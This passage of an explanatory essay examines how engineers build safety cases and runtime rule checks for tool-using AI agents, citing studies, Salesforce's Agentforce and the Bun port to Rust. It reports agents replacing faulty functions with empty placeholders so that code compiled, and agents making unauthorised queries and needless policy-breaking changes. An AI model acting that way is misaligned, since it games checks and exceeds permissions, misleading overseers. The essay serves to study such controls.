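| Staged trials | The system can do little damage during the trial | A column with its own alarms and interlocks |
| Operating records | The system and its conditions stay the same | A fleet running one software version |

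A safety case combines this evidence, so it carries over only as far as the evidence does.

### An agent that handles refunds

Suppose a shop gives an agent four tools, which look up an order, issue a refund, message the customer and pass the case to a person. (All figures for this shop are invented.)

The shop can describe most of the operating domain with a few parameters, such as price, days since delivery and reason for return. It can also count how often each kind of request occurs in its past records, which is very hard for a carmaker to do for traffic. But customers' wording has no range that engineers can sample evenly, and some models handle rewording poorly. Engineers can therefore infer less about the next message from one correct answer than they can about a cut-in at 21 metres from a safe response to one at 20.

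A shield is feasible because the shop's own software determines what each tool does to an order, so engineers can write the model down. For antennas, they had to estimate it from data. But the model covers only what the shop records, and the database doesn't show whether a vase arrived broken. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that the value of rules that refer to earlier steps depends as much on what the agent's log records as on what the rule language can express.

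The agent's fallback is to move no money and pass the case to a person. This is safe at almost any point, but the shop has to link some steps so that the agent can't stop between them. If the agent cancels an order and stops before issuing the refund, the customer has neither the goods nor the money. The shop also needs enough staff to handle the cases the agent passes on.

Staged trials suit the shop well because it can cap the damage. It would take 299 correct refunds in a row to show an error rate below 1%. If the agent handles ten refunds a day of up to $50 each, the trial would take 30 days and put at most about $15,000 at risk.

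The operating record restarts whenever the shop changes the model or its refund policy. At 1,000 refunds a day, the shop could collect the 3,000 needed to rule out an error rate above 0.1% in three days, but finding out whether they were all correct would be harder. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied an inexpensive model on simulated airline customer service. In 78% of the model's failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error. The shop therefore needs people to check a random sample of refunds, and only the checked ones count towards the record.

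### An agent with access to the company's systems

Suppose the shop's operations manager has an agent that can read and edit files, run commands, send email and change databases. Its operating domain is any task the manager might give it. Test designers can sample such tasks but can't list them all, and because tasks rarely repeat, a hundred past successes are weak evidence that the agent will succeed at the next one.

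Unlike those controllers, a general AI agent doesn't have a fixed set of actions. A single tool that runs commands allows an unlimited number of them, and the effect of each depends on the other programs on the computer. Stopping the agent isn't always safe, since a half-moved database may be worse than a fully moved one. The damage can also extend beyond the task, since an agent asked to tidy up old records could lose current ones.

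The firm can restore some of these conditions by restricting what the agent can reach. It can start the agent with read-only access, then let it change copies of the firm's systems, and only later let it change the live ones. Working on a copy limits the damage and leaves a safe state to return to. Containing the agent this way doesn't make its tasks easier to describe, so scenario tests and operating records remain weak evidence.

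### How engineers write rules for tool calls

Several systems check an agent's tool calls before they take effect. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In one example, a money transfer triggers a check of whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and if so, the user is asked to confirm. Other rules stop the agent, carry out a different action or ask the model to reconsider. For the shop, a refund could trigger a check of whether the amount exceeds the price paid, and if so, the rule would stop the agent.

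He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, write rules as logical formulas about the whole sequence of calls. One of their airline rules is, in words:

for every refund, there is an earlier lookup of the same booking, and the refund amount comes from that lookup

This rule blocks an agent that makes up an amount, even a plausible one. A language model drafted the formulas and the researchers corrected them, which took a few hours for each set of tasks.

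A rule that checks only the next call can let an agent reach a dead end, as a one-step filter would have done in the antenna example. In the retail tasks that several of these studies use, the policy allows one modification per order, so an agent that changes the items first, which is allowed, can no longer correct the address. In work by He and colleagues, the agent writes a plan before it acts. A program tries to prove that no path through the plan breaks a rule or gets stuck, and the agent revises the plan if the proof fails. During the task, a monitor blocks any call that would break a rule, and the plan shows the agent how to continue. With Claude Opus 4.6, this method raised the cost of an airline task from about $0.32 to $0.80.

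Translating a written policy into rules can produce rules that don't work. In *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a language model turned an instruction to authenticate the customer first into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication was complete, including the only two tools that could authenticate anyone. Yu and colleagues catch such errors by comparing each rule with the descriptions of the tools. When they switched these checks off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

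*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) also extracts rules from policy documents, but a second language model helps to judge each action. ShieldAgent found 90.1% of the violated rules and missed the rest, with a false alarm rate of 4.8%. A fixed check can't miss a violation in this way if its rule covers the case and its data are correct.

### Breaches prevented and work blocked

Four teams tested rules on the same 50 simulated airline tasks. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading models, and the table gives the average of their results. The teams used different set-ups, so figures are comparable only within each row.

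| Agent's model | Kind of rules | Tasks completed without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Four hand-written checks | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | The same four checks | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Rules compiled from the policy | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Three leading models | Logical rules | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Checked plan and logical rules | 64.0% | 88.0% |

Rules raised success in every row. On these tasks, a forbidden change usually causes failure by leaving the database in the wrong state, so blocking the change gives the agent another chance to succeed.

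On retail tasks, the average for the three leading models rose only from 86.3% to 87.4%, and Gemma's score fell slightly, by an amount that could be chance. Opus 4.6 improved from 53.5% to 90.4%. Part of that gain probably reflects a poor starting point, because He and colleagues ran the model at a low reasoning setting, and the older Opus 4.5 completed 88.4% in Palumbo and colleagues' test with no rules. Reddy and colleagues saw little benefit in retail because the tools there already reject many forbidden changes. The shop's simplest protection is therefore to build the limit into the refund tool.

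Yu and colleagues also counted breaches, using a separate set of hand-written rules. With enforcement, the share of the agent's changes to the airline database that broke a rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. The policy requires the customer's confirmation, and the first figure drops to 36.8% if one "yes" can count for several announced changes. The agent made 116 changes with enforcement and 353 without it, yet it completed no fewer tasks, so it evidently didn't need most of the changes it no longer made. He and colleagues report no breaches, but they count breaches with the same formulas that their monitor enforces, so this result was almost guaranteed.

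Some rules can be enforced with very little loss of useful work. In another of Palumbo and colleagues' tests, agents needed a supervisor's approval before querying a drug database. They made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials when the rule was not enforced. Under enforcement, they received no data before approval, still answered correctly every time, and took about eight seconds longer. In a test on household robots, AgentSpec's rules prevented every hazardous task, while the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

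Restrictions reduce task completion much more when the work is open-ended. On tasks that involved files, documents and a command line, Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% without rules and 18.6% under He and colleagues' system. Without the rules, it completed only 11.6% without a breach, so a firm that needs compliance would still gain from the system. Palumbo and colleagues tried two policies that restrict actions according to where the agent's information came from. Completion of ordinary tasks fell from 83.7% to 62.5% under one policy and to 33.2% under the other.

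One of Yu and colleagues' banking tasks helps explain these losses. The user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the account number appears only in the bill. A rule allows payments only to accounts the user has named or paid before, so it blocks the payment. The rule is sensible, but the user wanted the agent to read the bill for them. On workplace messaging tasks, broadening one such rule cut completion from 57.1% to 14.3%.

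These results support the objection that tight limits defeat the purpose of general agents. The objection is weak for the refund agent, whose permitted actions the shop can list in advance, but strong for the operations agent, which is useful because it can act on things nobody listed.

### Rules that are consistently wrong

A fixed rule behaves the same way every time, even when it is wrong. In a telecom test, Yu and colleagues' policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The language model turned this into a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they make sense. The rule passed every structural check. The team found the error by replaying the rule over records of an agent working without rules. It would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

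Replay works well here because a fixed rule gives the same result on the same record. An engineer can find the fault before it affects a customer and remove it with one correction. But someone still has to know what the right result was. Yu and colleagues' airline rules also blocked some cabin upgrades that the policy allows. Comparing them with the hand-written reference rules could not reveal this mistake because both sets contained it.

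Consistency can make an error worse for the people it affects. If an erratic agent wrongly refuses a customer, the customer may succeed by asking again, but a faulty rule will refuse them every time. The shop should prefer the consistent error only if it has a way to notice it, such as complaints that reach someone who can change the rule.

### Fixed steps in a commercial product

Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, has moved some decisions in its agent product, Agentforce, from the language model to fixed steps. According to Tech Brew's *How Salesforce is trying to get companies to trust agents* (2025), the company added a programming language called Agent Script for "more determinism and more control". Holmes and McLaughlin, in *Salesforce Executives Say Trust in Large Language Models Has Declined*, report that executives were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes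 works better when it relies less on language models.

The company's reasons are about dependability. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* reports that Sanjna Parulekar, who works in product marketing, cited the models' randomness and tendency to ignore instructions. Agents also lost track of their task when customers asked distracting questions. A Salesforce spokesperson told Salesforce Ben, a site for users of the software, that "90% consistency is not okay" in financial services or healthcare.

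The commentary *What the “Salesforce Capitulated on LLMs” crowd reveals about the chatbot fallacy* reports that some customers found that models began to omit steps when they had more than eight instructions, and that one company, Vivint, discovered that its agent was not sending satisfaction surveys despite clear instructions. A fixed step that sends the survey after each case would have prevented this, but a rule that only blocks actions could not have, because the agent did nothing forbidden. The plans described by He and colleagues can also require a later action, such as reading a file back after writing it.

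Salesforce recommends using ordinary program logic for routing, validation, formatting and permissions, and the model for ambiguity, trade-offs and conversation. In the shop, the model would read the customer's message and identify the reason for the return. A program would then look up the order, calculate the amount and pay it. Some buyers also want this separation to protect data. An executive at the retailer Williams-Sonoma told VentureBeat that Agentforce helped keep the AI from searching all customer and order data.

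The commentary denies that Salesforce has retreated from AI and argues that businesses always needed this layer of control. Salesforce has a commercial interest in describing the problem as one that its new features solve. But its reasons are consistent with the survey of deployed agents, in which most interviewed teams had also laid out the workflow in advance. Salesforce's chief legal officer, Sabastian Niles, acknowledged to Tech Brew that eliminating hallucinations completely might also mean losing creativity.

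### Checking the result and letting the process vary

A firm can instead let an agent work in any way and check the result before it takes effect. The refund agent could look up orders in any sequence, as long as a program compares the final amount with the order before any money moves. Many rules on tool calls already check single actions this way, but a larger piece of work needs a much more extensive check.

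In Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, the creator of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, describes moving its 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. One engineer supervised up to 64 copies of Claude at a time, at a cost of about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. (Bun belongs to Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Sumner works there.)

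The process was unpredictable. Two minutes into the main run, copies of Claude were using version-control commands that interfered with one another's unfinished work. When Sumner told them to make the code compile, they replaced faulty functions with empty placeholders. The computer ran out of disk space and crashed several times. These problems didn't affect Bun's users, because the old version stayed in place until the new one had passed its tests.

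The result could be checked because the new program was supposed to behave like the old one, and Bun's tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they ran on both versions unchanged. They made more than a million individual checks on each of three operating systems. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, and the agents had skipped or deleted none of them. This mattered because code full of empty functions, such as the placeholders, can compile but can't pass tests of what the functions do.

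Sumner also had agents translate three files as a trial before they began on all 1,448. Two other copies of Claude checked each change for errors, and they saw the new code but not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it. The Rust compiler also rejects many of the kinds of memory errors found in the old version.

The port still introduced 19 known faults, all since repaired. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the agents had put a necessary operation inside a debugging check. Rust leaves such checks out of finished releases, so the software worked in debugging versions but failed in the version users would run. The 3/n rule can't turn a million checks of one program into a failure rate, because the checks aren't independent trials.

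Some evidence also comes from use. Willison (2026) found the new version inside a copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, before Bun had formally released it. Sumner reports that the switch made Claude Code start 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise barely anyone noticed.

Few tasks come with a working original and a test suite of this size. For a new program, somebody has to write the tests, and an agent that writes both the program and the tests may build the same misunderstanding into each. The shop can check the amount of a refund but not whether the vase was broken. If the operations agent recommends dropping a supplier, no test can confirm that the advice is right.

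Checking the result also doesn't prevent harm during the work, such as the operations agent emailing a customer list to the wrong person while preparing a perfect report. Even the Bun port needed limits on how the work was done. Sumner told the agents not to use the version-control commands that had caused the collisions. Some of Bun's tests strained the whole machine, so the operating system capped the memory and processor time they could use.
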